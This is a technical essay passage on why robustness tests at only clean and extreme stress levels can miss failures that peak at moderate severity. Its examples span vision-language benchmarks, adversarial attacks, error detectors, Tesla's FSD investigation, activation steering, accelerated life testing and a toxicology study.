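When low-severity glass blur was added to MMBench images, 8.4% of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers went from right to wrong and its accuracy fell by 7.0 points, so about 1.4% went from wrong to right. The share of answers that changed correctness is therefore d = 0.098, and the net loss is δ = 0.070. With 869 questions, the standard error is 1.0 point. The 95% interval for the loss is about 5 to 9 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

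The reversal is less certain. The same model lost 7.0 points at low severity and 5.4 at mid severity, a difference of 1.6. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed between those two levels. If 4% did, the standard error is 0.68 points and the interval runs from 0.3 to 2.9. If 8% did, the standard error is 0.96 points and the interval includes zero. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a standard error of 1.8 points, which is too large because both levels use the same questions.

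The difference between low and high severity is easier to distinguish from noise. For the Qwen3-VL family it is 2.86 points, which is more than two standard errors unless about 18% or more of the answers changed between the two levels. No Qwen3-VL model changed more than about 13% of its answers between clean pictures and low severity. However, glass blur stood out among 42 corruptions, and the most striking of many results tends to be partly luck. The result recurred on a second set of questions, which counts in its favour, but a firm conclusion would need a fresh sample and one of the confirmation methods described later.

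### Violation rates and what chance would produce

Nine models and 42 corruptions give 378 response curves for each set of questions. The violation rates of 30.2% and 56.1% mentioned earlier correspond to 114 curves on MMBench and 212 on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues conclude from these rates that visible severity is an unreliable guide to difficulty.

The paper defines a violation in two ways. In the text, a curve violates the order if the loss shrinks from low to mid or from mid to high, so ties don't count. The caption of the table that gives the rates requires the loss to increase strictly, so ties do count. Ties are likely to be common with losses this small. A corruption that changed no answers would be a violation only under the caption's definition.

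Chance alone produces many violations. If severity had no effect on a model, all six possible orders of its three losses would be equally likely. Only one of the six increases at both steps, so 5 in 6 curves (83%) would violate the order. Ties would lower this figure under the first definition and raise it under the second.

Both observed rates are well below 83%, so severity does affect difficulty. The average rank correlation between severity and loss also supports this. It is 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation.

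Noise could nevertheless account for most of the violations. On MMBench, 94 of the 378 curves show a loss of at most one point at high severity, and on MMMU-Pro 188 do. If severity has no effect in those cases, chance would produce about 78 violations on MMBench and 157 on MMMU-Pro, or roughly two thirds and three quarters of all violations on each benchmark. These estimates are rough because some nearly flat curves may contain small real effects, or a real peak that has disappeared by the high setting.

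Sampling error will sometimes make a rising curve appear to fall. On MMMU-Pro, the average loss grows by 0.47 points from low to mid severity and by 0.76 from mid to high. If 4% of answers change at each step, the standard error of each increase is 0.87 points, which is larger than either increase. A true rise of 0.47 points would then look like a fall in about 29% of samples, and a true rise of 0.76 points in about 19%. So even if every curve rose at the average pace, more than 40% would appear to fall at one or both steps.

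The standard error may be even larger. The published clean accuracies on MMMU-Pro include 31.5% and 40.7%, which no whole number of correct answers out of 532 can produce. A total of 324 questions would fit all nine clean accuracies and would raise the standard error to 1.1 points.

A violation can also occur without an interior peak. Solarization violates the order in both families in the table above, yet an endpoint test would find its worst result. The 30.2% and 56.1% are therefore not estimates of how often an endpoint test misses the highest failure rate.

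Other results in the same paper support testing the extremes. The average loss rose with severity on both sets of questions. Losses of more than ten points occurred in 2 of the 378 MMBench curves at low severity, 9 at mid severity and 38 at high severity. On both sets, each of the nine main models had its largest single loss at high severity. On MMBench, that loss always came from upsampling and was between 26.3 and 33.9 points.

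The only exception was Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, one of the two thinking models, whose largest loss on MMMU-Pro was 19.1 points, under mid-severity upsampling. The thinking models generate their answers with some randomness, so a different setting might have been the worst in a second run.

Testing all 42 corruptions at only the clean and severe levels would thus have identified the worst case for each main model on each set of questions, but it would still have given a wrong estimate of how much harm glass blur can do.

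### Adversarial attacks that weaken with a larger budget

Some measured peaks come from a fault in the test. An *adversarial attack* is a search for a small change to an input that makes a model misclassify it. The stress variable is usually the budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) defines *robust accuracy* at ε as the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε.

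True robust accuracy can't rise as the attacker's budget grows. Every change allowed at a budget of 2 is also allowed at 4, so any attack that fools the model at 2 also works at 4. Accuracy can rise with severity, however, because a picture at severity 3 is tested only with level 3 damage, not with level 2 damage as well.

Measured robust accuracy can rise as the attack budget grows, because the attack's search can miss changes that would fool the model. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports an extreme case from attacks on classifiers for voting ballots. At a budget of 64/255, where 255/255 is the full range of a pixel, the APGD attack reduced the robust accuracy of a VGG-16 network to zero. At 255/255, the measured value was 45.3%. The larger budget allowed every change that had worked at 64/255, so the true value was still zero.

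APGD changes the picture step by step to increase a loss function. In these results the loss was cross-entropy, which is commonly used to train classifiers. With a different loss, DLR, robust accuracy never rose with the budget in any model tested.

Researchers therefore use the shape of the curve to check the attack. If the success rate ever drops as the budget grows, the attack is probably flawed, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences. The guide recommends plotting the whole curve and extending it until the attack succeeds on every input. At a budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn any picture into solid grey, so no classifier can truly beat random guessing there.

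*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats the same irregularity as a sign that a defence has made the gradient useless to attackers without removing the model's weaknesses. Most attacks follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input increases the loss fastest. Against such a defence, they get stuck and the model looks robust.

*Keep It Real* (2025) applies a related check to defences that compress a picture before classifying it. A 400-step attack with a high budget defeated every model except Hyperprior, whose apparent robustness the paper attributes to masked gradients.

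Although a success rate that falls as the budget grows is good evidence that an attack is flawed, a steady rise is only weak evidence that it is sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence, Parametric Noise Injection, that shows none of the five usual warning signs of obscured gradients, one of which is a success rate that fails to grow with the budget. An attack that estimates gradients in a way suited to randomised defences still broke it, and the paper concludes that most of its apparent robustness came from obscured gradients.

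### Networks that fail partway to the trained perturbation

A real interior peak can occur when the stress variable is a perturbation's exact length rather than its maximum length. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measured such a peak in a network trained to resist attacks. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of fixed length, here 8/255, along the sign of the gradient.

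The network was trained on pictures perturbed by full FGSM steps. For the first 12 passes through the training data, longer steps lowered its accuracy more. Around the 13th, its accuracy against full FGSM steps suddenly rose, while its accuracy against PGD, a stronger attack made of many small steps, fell to zero. Researchers call this *catastrophic overfitting*. Afterwards, accuracy along the FGSM direction was lowest at about 20% of the full step length and recovered as the step grew longer. Testing only on clean pictures and full FGSM steps would have missed the failure.

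Training had a strong effect at one step length and much less at shorter ones. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that the network had formed a new decision boundary, so it misclassified pictures altered by a short step but classified them correctly again after a full step.

Two later papers describe the same pattern. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), the loss after catastrophic overfitting is highest at perturbation sizes in the middle of the budget. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes models that appear robust at the maximum perturbation but fail at a smaller one.

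Catastrophic overfitting doesn't always produce a peak. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with a one-step version of another attack, DeepFool, the network also lost its robustness to PGD, but longer perturbations still did more harm than shorter ones throughout. DeepFool chooses its own step length, and after the collapse its steps became too short to be effective.

Even in the FGSM network, batch-by-batch tracking of training showed that accuracy against PGD had already fallen to zero before the peak appeared and short FGSM steps became more harmful than long ones. During that earlier phase, FGSM steps of every tested length had almost the same small effect. A graded test along the FGSM direction would therefore have produced a nearly flat, reassuring curve for a network that PGD could defeat on every picture.

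## Errors that go undetected at moderate shift

A system whose error rate rises with each increase in shift can do most of its harm at moderate shift if a safeguard catches most of its errors at severe shift. Suppose a machine reads the addresses on parcels and passes any label it has low confidence in to a clerk. It reads clean labels correctly. It can't read rain-soaked labels, but its confidence in them is so low that nearly all go to the clerk. On slightly smudged labels, it reads some 3s as 8s with high confidence, and those parcels go to the wrong house. A test on only clean and soaked labels would find almost no misdelivered parcels.

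If e(s) is the error rate at stress level s and q(s) is the share of errors that the system flags, the undetected error rate is

U(s) = e(s) × (1 − q(s)).

The formula has the same form as the doorway lamp formula in the previous section, except that a flag only gives someone the chance not to act on an error and doesn't prevent it.

A refusal to answer or a handover also counts as a flag. In a model cascade, for example, a small model keeps the inputs it is confident about and hands the rest to a larger one. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) points out that corruption can distort that confidence and so change which inputs the small model keeps.

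### A worked example

Let stress run from 0 to 6, with error rate e(s) and flag rate d(s) given by

e(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(s − 3)))
d(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(s − 4))).

Both curves are S-shaped. Errors reach 50% at s = 3 and flags reach 50% at s = 4, so the detector lags one unit behind the errors. Assume that at any given level the detector flags right and wrong answers equally often, which makes q(s) equal to d(s). In percentages of all inputs:

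| Stress level | Errors | Flags | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 1.8 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 11.9 | 44.0 |
| 3.5 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 53.4 |
| 4 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 44.0 |
| 5 | 98.2 | 88.1 | 11.7 |
| 6 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 1.8 |

Testing only at the endpoints would give undetected error rates of 0.2% and 1.8%, but at s = 3.5 more than half of all inputs lead to an undetected error.

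Research on *selective prediction*, in which a model may decline to answer, usually reports two other quantities. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) defines *coverage* as the fraction of inputs that the model answers and *selective risk* as the error rate among those answers. Their product is the undetected error rate. At s = 6, coverage is 1.8% and selective risk is 99.8%. Selective risk rises across the whole scale, while undetected error rises and then falls. Selective risk is the relevant measure for a customer who receives an unflagged answer at s = 6, because that answer is almost certainly wrong, while a depot manager who counts misdelivered parcels per thousand needs the undetected error rate.

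An endpoint test can also make this detector look excellent, even though it does no better at any single level than flagging inputs at random. At s = 3.5, it flags 27% of the errors and 27% of the correct answers. On a pool with equal numbers of inputs from s = 0 and s = 6, however, it flags 98% of the errors and only 0.3% of the correct answers, because it separates severe inputs from clean ones and nearly all the errors in the pool come from severe inputs.

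### Earlier alarms and better-aimed alarms

Let t be the stress level at which the flag rate reaches 50%, so t = 4 in the example. Undetected errors peak halfway between 3 and t, at a height of

[1 / (1 + exp(3 − t))]².

Correct answers that the detector flags needlessly peak at the same level, at a height of [1 / (1 + exp(t − 3))]². Moving the detector gives these results, again in percentages of all inputs:

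| Flags reach 50% at | Level of both peaks | Undetected errors at the peak | Needless flags at the peak | Undetected errors at s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 5 | 4 | 77.6 | 1.4 | 11.9 |
| t = 4 | 3.5 | 53.4 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| t = 3 | 3 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0.2 |
| t = 2 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 53.4 | 0.03 |

An earlier alarm lowers the peak in undetected errors but causes more needless flags. With t = 2, the clerk at the parcel depot would at worst have to reread 53% of all labels even though the machine had read them correctly. A manager who tires of this might raise the threshold for a flag, which moves t up again and brings the undetected errors back. Moving t from 3 to 4 adds 28 points to undetected errors at the peak, but at the ends of the range it adds only about 1.5 points (s = 6) and nothing noticeable (s = 0).

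A good detector also flags wrong answers more often than right ones. For a given error rate e and flag rate d, the undetected error rate must satisfy

max(0, e − d) ≤ U ≤ min(e, 1 − d).

U is at its lower limit when the detector flags wrong answers first, and at its upper limit when it flags right answers first. At s = 3.5, the limits are 46% and 73%. Even flagging wrong answers first leaves a large peak because there are too few flags. At both ends of the range, the limits are less than 0.3 points apart, so testing only there can't show which answers a detector flags first.

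In *TERMon* (2026), researchers damaged the networks themselves by flipping bits in their stored weights, then recorded how often a monitor flagged the resulting inferences. The monitor flagged about 1% of inferences when the flips did no harm, about 67% when accuracy had dropped by 50 points, 81% when it had dropped by 62 points and essentially 100% when it had dropped by about 73 points.

If those flags were equally likely to fall on right and wrong answers, undetected errors would make up at least 17% of inferences at the 50-point loss, at least 11% at the 62-point loss and almost none at the largest losses, so they would peak at an intermediate level of shift. But the published rates don't establish such a peak, because with 67% of inferences flagged, flags concentrated on wrong answers could have covered most or all of the errors.

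The peak would also be hard to find by counting flips. In one series of cumulative flips, accuracy fell by 73.8 points after 100 flips, returned to normal after 200, and fell by 73.8 points again after 500.

### Weak alarms under mild corruption

Many detectors test for corrupted inputs rather than errors. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) compares seven methods of telling clean CIFAR-10 pictures from the corrupted ones in CIFAR-10-C. Each method's score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots the share of flagged pictures that are corrupted against the share of corrupted pictures that are flagged. With equal numbers of clean and corrupted pictures, random flagging would score about 50.

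Using ordinary confidence as the warning signal gave scores of 56.4, 61.9, 65.9, 69.9 and 75.0 at severities 1 to 5. Every method improved at each step, and the best score rose from only 59.0 at severity 1 to 79.7 at severity 5. *GEM-FI* (2026), which reports the same trend, attributes the weak detection at mild severities to inputs that still contain enough evidence of the class to keep the model's confidence high. High confidence does no harm while the answers are right, but it becomes a problem when errors increase faster than the warning signal does.

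These scores don't show whether undetected errors peak before severity 5. The average error rate of Guha Majumdar and Saha's unmodified network on CIFAR-10-C rose by about a third from severity 4 to severity 5. Undetected errors would fall over that step only if the unflagged share of errors shrank by more than a quarter. If it shrank by less, they would still be rising at the benchmark's highest severity. Similarly, if the worked example ended at s = 3.5, its highest rate would be at the severe end, and an endpoint test would find it.

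A monitor can detect a weak shift more reliably by combining evidence from many inputs. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) does this with the entropy of a network's predictions, a measure of how evenly the network spreads probability over the classes. In the image experiment, the monitor receives up to 50 clean images for calibration and then a stream of 5,000 corrupted ones. The main results cover corruption severity 5, and an appendix covers severities 1 to 4.

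Errors go undetected until such a monitor raises an alarm. The expected number of undetected errors is roughly the error rate multiplied by the number of inputs before the alarm. Suppose a mild shift causes 2% errors and triggers the alarm after 4,000 inputs, so that 80 errors go undetected. A moderate shift that causes 20% errors and triggers it after 1,000 inputs would leave 200 undetected, and a severe shift that causes 60% errors and triggers it after 20 inputs would leave 12. A fast alarm at severity 5 is therefore poor evidence about the damage from a moderate shift.

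### Equal damage with less warning

Two shifts can lower accuracy equally while lowering confidence by different amounts. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares ordinary corruptions with unseen subtypes of a familiar class. For example, a network might learn the class "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on others. Such inputs are *near out-of-distribution*, meaning they differ from the training data but closely resemble it.

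The more a corruption lowers accuracy, the more it usually lowers confidence, so the comparison needs equal accuracy losses. The researchers interpolated along each corruption's severity curve to the point where it lowered accuracy as much as the subtype shift did, then averaged over every corruption that could reach that point. At equal accuracy loss, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points and unseen subtypes lowered it by 9.9. The drop in confidence was smaller for subtypes on every dataset.

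In the worked example, this would mean that the detector has a higher t for unseen breeds than for blur. A team that chose its confidence threshold using blurred and noisy pictures would probably miss more errors on unseen breeds than it expected from its tests.

Over-confidence, defined as average confidence minus accuracy, also varies with the type of corruption. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measured it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and found it was largest for noise, at 38 points on average. Confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.815, where 0.5 would be chance. Part of that separation may come from pooling easy and hard corruptions, as with the detector in the worked example.

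For inputs corrupted by noise, adding scores that measure how consistent a network's decisions stay under small perturbations raised the AUC by 0.13. The method was fitted on the same corruption, so a team would need labelled examples of the noise to expect a gain this large.

Flags can also become worse at picking out errors as shift increases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares real classifiers with an ideal one that declines the inputs it would get wrong before any others. The gap widened as shift grew, in a simple two-dimensional problem and across three severities of CIFAR-10-C. The paper describes the classifiers as becoming "over-confidently wrong". However, the gap is measured across all possible thresholds, and a deployed system usually has one fixed threshold and may decline more inputs as its confidence drops. Undetected errors can therefore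 either peak and then fall or rise steadily as the gap widens.

### When undetected errors keep rising

Undetected errors don't peak at moderate shift if the detector never responds. In *Topological Uncertainty* (2021), Lacombe, Ike and colleagues trained a network on MNIST handwritten digits and inverted up to 500 randomly chosen pixels in each of 1,000 test pictures. Accuracy dropped sharply, but the network's confidence stayed very close to 1. A confidence threshold would have flagged hardly any errors at any level of corruption, so undetected errors would have risen along with the total, and testing at the severe end would have revealed the problem.

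A different detector could have produced a differently shaped curve for the same network. Lacombe and colleagues also calculated a score that compares activity in every layer with the typical activity for training pictures of the predicted class. This score did rise as they inverted more pixels. An alarm based on it might have caught most errors when many pixels were inverted, while still missing many errors at moderate levels. The researchers warn that the link they observed between the score and accuracy is not guaranteed.

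A warning signal can also respond, but too weakly. *Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a size chosen on calibration data so that the set contains the right answer at a target rate. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested this with a 90% target on three families of vision-language models under Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and motion blur. The sets grew with severity, yet they contained the right class less often:

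| | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.5% | 86.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 88.4% | 75.6% |
| SigLIP | 88.5% | 70.0% |

The 90% target assumes that calibration and test inputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities. Calibrating on clean pictures and then using the system on noisy ones breaks this assumption. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) states the same condition for conformal risk control, a related method.

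When a set misses the right answer, whether the error goes undetected depends on how the user handles large sets. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the sets contained 146 to 271 classes on average. Few users would mistake such a long list for an answer, and a rule that sent any set of more than ten classes to a person would catch most of these cases. Under that rule, undetected errors could peak at a lower severity, where the sets are still small enough to look useful.

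Some measures of silent failure don't account for how many errors a model makes. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) reports the over-confident error rate, which is the share of a model's wrong answers given with high confidence, and treats a rise under corruption as a sign of silent failure. This share can fall while undetected errors become more common. If the error rate rises from 10% to 40% and the over-confident share falls from 60% to 30%, confident errors still double, from 6% to 12% of all answers.

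A team might flag possible errors by looking for disagreement with a second model instead of using confidence. But the same study found that different models increasingly failed on the same examples, with the shared core of difficult examples growing from 17 to 103 and then 122 across three successive conditions. Disagreement could still catch some of these errors, because two models that fail on the same example may give different wrong answers.

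### Tesla's driver assistance in reduced visibility

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a deployed system with a detector and a human fallback. FSD uses only cameras to perceive the road, and the driver has to supervise it. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect a degraded camera view and warn the driver.

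On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne obscurants, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

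Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In the document opening its engineering analysis, NHTSA extends its concern to the updated software. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA will also examine six more incidents that may be related.

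The crashes resemble undetected errors at moderate stress, since the cars kept driving in conditions that impaired their cameras and the drivers got a late warning or none. However, the documents don't report rates of crashes or missed detections at different levels of visibility, so they can't show whether the risk is highest at intermediate levels. They also don't report how many drives had a timely alert.

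NHTSA has asked Tesla for data that could help fill these gaps. In a letter dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asks in which reduced-visibility conditions FSD keeps driving, in which it hands over to the driver, and which it cannot recognise. Where the decision to hand over depends on severity, Tesla must state what separates the two outcomes and how long detection, alert and handover take. NHTSA also requests alert thresholds and counts of missed detections.

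NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and the braking they caused, and whether those changes affected the rate of missed detections. Another of its questions is why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. If the driver doesn't notice an alert, the error goes undetected in practice, even though the software recognised the problem.

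Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including the one about reducing false detections. The question about which conditions FSD recognises kept its August deadline. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after 13 October 2026, still describes the investigation in the present tense.

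## Severe tests that end up measuring something else

A failure can drop out of a severe test because a different failure takes its place. Suppose a company uses software to transcribe orders that customers place by phone. With some background noise, the software sometimes writes "fifty" for "fifteen", and the customer receives the wrong quantity. In very loud noise, it usually produces no transcript, and the customer has to call again. In percentages of calls:

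| | Quiet | Some noise | Loud noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transcript | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong quantity | 2 | 18 | 6 |
| Either failure | 2 | 28 | 86 |

*Masking* happens when one failure hides another by taking over at higher stress. The total failure rate in the table rises at every step, so it has no interior peak, and an endpoint test would correctly show that loud noise is worst. But the test would show wrong quantities in only 2% and 6% of calls at the two endpoints, and the company would probably work on the missing transcripts first.

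Let b(s) be the share of calls without a transcript at stress level s, and m(s) the share of the remaining calls with a wrong quantity. Calls with a wrong quantity make up (1 − b)m of all calls, and the total failure rate is 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m). If b and m both rise, the total can't fall, but the share of all calls with a wrong quantity can. In the example, m rises from 2% to 20% to 30%, so the software becomes less accurate at each step even though fewer wrong orders go out in loud noise than in moderate noise.

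Masking can happen because the task has become impossible, because the outputs are unusable, or because an unrelated fault strikes first.

### Photographs with nothing left to recognise

*SnapBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that let a user photograph an object and ask a short question about it, such as what kind of flower it is. The system searches a gallery for matching pictures. The test has 1,145 photographs with questions and 15 types of image damage at three severities. Averaged over 16 models, the first result was correct for 63.2% of the undamaged photographs. Damage lowered this by 0.8, 3.8 and 11.2 points at severities 1, 2 and 3.

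Some types of damage made little difference until severity 3, when accuracy collapsed. One possible reason is that the photographs no longer contained the evidence needed to answer, so no model could succeed, however robust. Chen and colleagues call this an answerability limit. To check for it, they had people judge whether the target was identifiable in 750 photographs at severity 3.

For five "cliff-type" operators (mosaic, watermark, low light, downscaling and cropping), the target was identifiable in only 10% of the photographs. Chen and colleagues attribute 89% of these operators' drop in accuracy at severity 3 to this loss of information. For three "gradual-type" operators (compression, motion blur and rotation), 95% of targets were identifiable, and they attribute 6% of the drop to lost information. They conclude that at severity 3 the cliff-type operators mostly test whether the question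 can be answered at all.

The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they look. Photographs with unidentifiable targets made up 90% of the cliff-type set. If 89% is their share of the drop, accuracy would have fallen about as much on photographs that people could recognise as on those they couldn't. On the same reading, the gradual-type figures are also close, at 6% of the drop and 5% of the set.

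The models also did better than a true limit would allow. At severity 3, cropping keeps 40% of the photograph and downscaling shrinks it to 4% of its original scale. Across these two operators, the first result was correct 47% of the time on average, and 71% for the best model. Even if all the identifiable photographs in the cliff-type group came from these two operators, only about 25% of their photographs would be identifiable, so the models must have answered at least 29% of the unidentifiable ones correctly on average. Every model scored below 25% when it matched the question's text against the gallery captions without the photograph.

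The damaged photographs therefore probably still contained useful traces, such as colours and rough shapes. Picking the best match from a gallery is also easier than naming an object without any options. A check by people is a good warning that a severity level may be too high, but it doesn't show the most that models can do.

*SnapBench* also illustrates how a severe test can hide plausible errors. Chen and colleagues inspected about 1,000 failed searches by two models. At mild severity, the usual failure was a similar but wrong item. After a slight loss of resolution, for example, a search for a smartphone returned the same phone in another colour. Severe cropping or darkness more often made the search fail completely, and a search with an overexposed photo of a cat returned an unrelated item. A user would notice an unrelated item but might well accept a lookalike. Chen and colleagues don't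 report how often each kind of failure occurred at each severity, so it is unknown whether lookalike errors become rarer under severe damage.

They suggest that a steady decline in the response curve indicates poor robustness and a sharp late drop indicates lost information, but the curve's shape alone isn't enough to tell the two apart. In the drone pictures described earlier, the mildest dimming stopped one detector from finding anyone. Another detector still found 45% of the people in the same pictures, so the first one's collapse can't have been due to a lack of information.

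### Replies that can't be scored

A severe setting can also leave the task possible but make some of the system's outputs unusable. The tester can then score only the usable outputs, which may not be typical.

Suppose a tester uses 100 simulated people to study an intervention that makes a language model express more gratitude, scored from 1 to 7. Half of them are more sensitive to it than the others. At moderate strength, the sensitive half score 6 and the others 4, for an average of 5. At high strength, the two halves would score 6.6 and 4.4, for an average of 5.5, but 45 of the sensitive ones produce gibberish. The remaining 55 replies average 4.6, so the tester sees a drop from 5 even though the intervention had a stronger effect on everyone.

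If a share p of the replies is usable and their average is x, the average for everyone must lie between

px + (1 − p) × 1 and px + (1 − p) × 7.

Setting every missing score to the lowest possible value gives the lower bound, and setting every missing score to the highest gives the upper bound. In the example, the bounds are 2.98 and 5.68. This range includes the true value, 5.5, but is too wide to show whether gratitude rose or fell.

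The tester should instead compare the 55 survivors with themselves. The same 55 averaged 4.18 at moderate strength, so their score rose by 0.42. This comparison gets the direction of the change right, but it describes a group in which only one in eleven is sensitive to the intervention.

*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (Fan, 2026) has the same problem. Psychologists sometimes induce a feeling by having people write about an event, such as a time when they felt grateful, before answering a questionnaire. Fan tested whether *activation steering*, which adds a vector to a language model's internal activations while it generates text, could replace the writing task when the model plays the participants. Fan calculated the gratitude vector from texts by human participants, half about gratitude and half about their morning routine. A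 second vector, representing lack of control, came from texts about events in which people did or didn't have control.

The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered as each of 100 personas based on survey data from real people. Another model extracted the ratings from its replies, and a reply without a complete set of ratings counted as a failure. The table gives Fan's results with the worst-case range for all 100 personas, calculated as above. The second score measures the sense of control, so a lower value means a stronger effect.

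| Steering strength | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude: usable replies | 100% | 100% | 97% | 72% |
| Gratitude: average of usable replies | 3.97 | 4.55 | 5.72 | 6.19 |
| Gratitude: range for all personas | 3.97 | 4.55 | 5.58–5.76 | 4.74–6.42 |
| Control: usable replies | 97% | 93% | 91% | 77% |
| Control: average of usable replies | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.86 | 2.39 |
| Control: range for all personas | 3.08–3.26 | 2.79–3.21 | 2.69–3.23 | 2.07–3.45 |

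Fan reports that both scores change monotonically with steering strength. The usable replies follow that pattern, but the missing ones could break it. With them included, the average gratitude score for all personas might have dropped at the highest strength, and the ranges for sense of control overlap at all four strengths.

Other conclusions hold whatever the missing personas would have answered. Without steering, when three personas were missing, the average sense of control was at least 4.15. At the highest strength it was at most 3.45, assuming every missing persona would have reported complete control, so steering lowered it. On the gratitude scale, personas that did the writing task averaged 4.85. Steering at strength 3.2 certainly produced a higher average. Steering at 3.9 did so among the 72 personas with usable replies, but not necessarily among all 100.

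Retries also raised the shares of usable replies. Fan allowed one retry for gratitude and two for lack of control. If attempts for each vector were independent and equally likely to succeed, a single attempt at the highest strength would succeed about 47% of the time for gratitude and 39% for lack of control. Lack of control would then be the more disruptive vector, even though its published share of usable replies is higher.

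A deeper objection to the bounds is that a model producing gibberish may have no gratitude score at all, rather than a missing one. On this view, the average for all personas has no meaning at high strength, and a tester should report the share of usable replies alongside the results for the remaining personas. Fan reports both, warns that results at the top strength depend on which replies were usable, and treats the falling share as a sign of excessive steering.

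However, steering can go wrong before any reply breaks down. Fan also measured elevation, a feeling related to gratitude. It averaged 3.70 after the writing task but 4.48 with steering at a strength of 2.5, where every gratitude reply was usable. A developer who reduced the strength until all replies were usable could stop at 2.5 and still have simulated participants that react too strongly.

### A different fault in the test chamber

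Engineers encountered masking long before anyone tested neural networks this way. In *accelerated life testing*, they run components at high temperature, voltage or current so that years of wear take weeks, then use a statistical model to predict how long the components will last in normal use. Meeker and Escobar (1998) warn in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* that such extrapolation has many dangers.

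Suppose a lamp's wiring would crack after 10 years in normal use, while its plastic lens would last 1,000 years. A hot test chamber makes the wiring fail 5 times as fast and the lens 5,000 times as fast. The wiring would crack after 2 years in the chamber, but the lens fails after 0.2 years, so the engineers see only lens failures. If they multiply 0.2 years by 5, they predict a life of 1 year, and if they multiply it by 5,000, they predict 1,000 years. Neither calculation gives the lamp's actual life of 10 years, because the wiring never failed in the test.

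*A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (2007) describes a test in which engineers measured how the output of light-emitting diodes (LEDs) faded over time at two current levels and six temperatures. They defined failure as a fall to 60% of the initial output. No LED reached that point during the test, so they extended each LED's fading trend to predict when it would.

A new failure mode appeared at the most severe setting, 130 °C and 40 milliamperes (mA). When the engineers first included these data, they got physically impossible estimates of the LEDs' life in normal use, at 20 °C and 20 mA. They left the data out of the final analysis. They could still estimate a trend because they had tested several levels, which would not have been possible if they had tested only the mildest and most severe settings.

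According to the review's guidelines, an accelerated test must produce the same failure mode that occurs in the field, and different mechanisms may accelerate at different rates, as in the lamp example. The reliability researcher Evans, cited in the review, considered it reasonable to speed up wear by a factor of 10 but called much larger factors "figments of the imagination".

Some testers still use a single extreme level. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* describes tests in which the tester exposes a few units to stress far above normal and claims a certain reliability if few or none fail. This resembles the safety margin discussed earlier, where passing a severe test is meant to cover all milder conditions. The claim holds only if the tester has correctly identified the dominant failure mechanism and the chosen stress speeds it up. If moisture corrodes a contact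 at room temperature but evaporates in a hot chamber, the unit can pass the severe test and fail in use. In a later paper, Meeker and his co-authors list predicting product life from such tests as one of the field's pitfalls.

### Deaths that hide an effect at lower doses

Toxicologists have the same difficulty when a high dose kills animals before a slower effect can develop. *Toxicology and Carcinogenesis Studies of 1,3-Butadiene* (US National Toxicology Program, 1993) describes an experiment that exposed mice for up to two years to a gas used to make synthetic rubber. None of the 50 unexposed males developed a malignant blood-vessel tumour of the heart. At 200 parts per million, 20 of 48 males did (42%), but at 625 parts per million only 4 of 73 did (5%). Lymphoma killed many of the mice at the highest dose before heart tumours could form. A study with only the unexposed group and the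 highest dose would have reported heart tumour rates of 0% and 5%.

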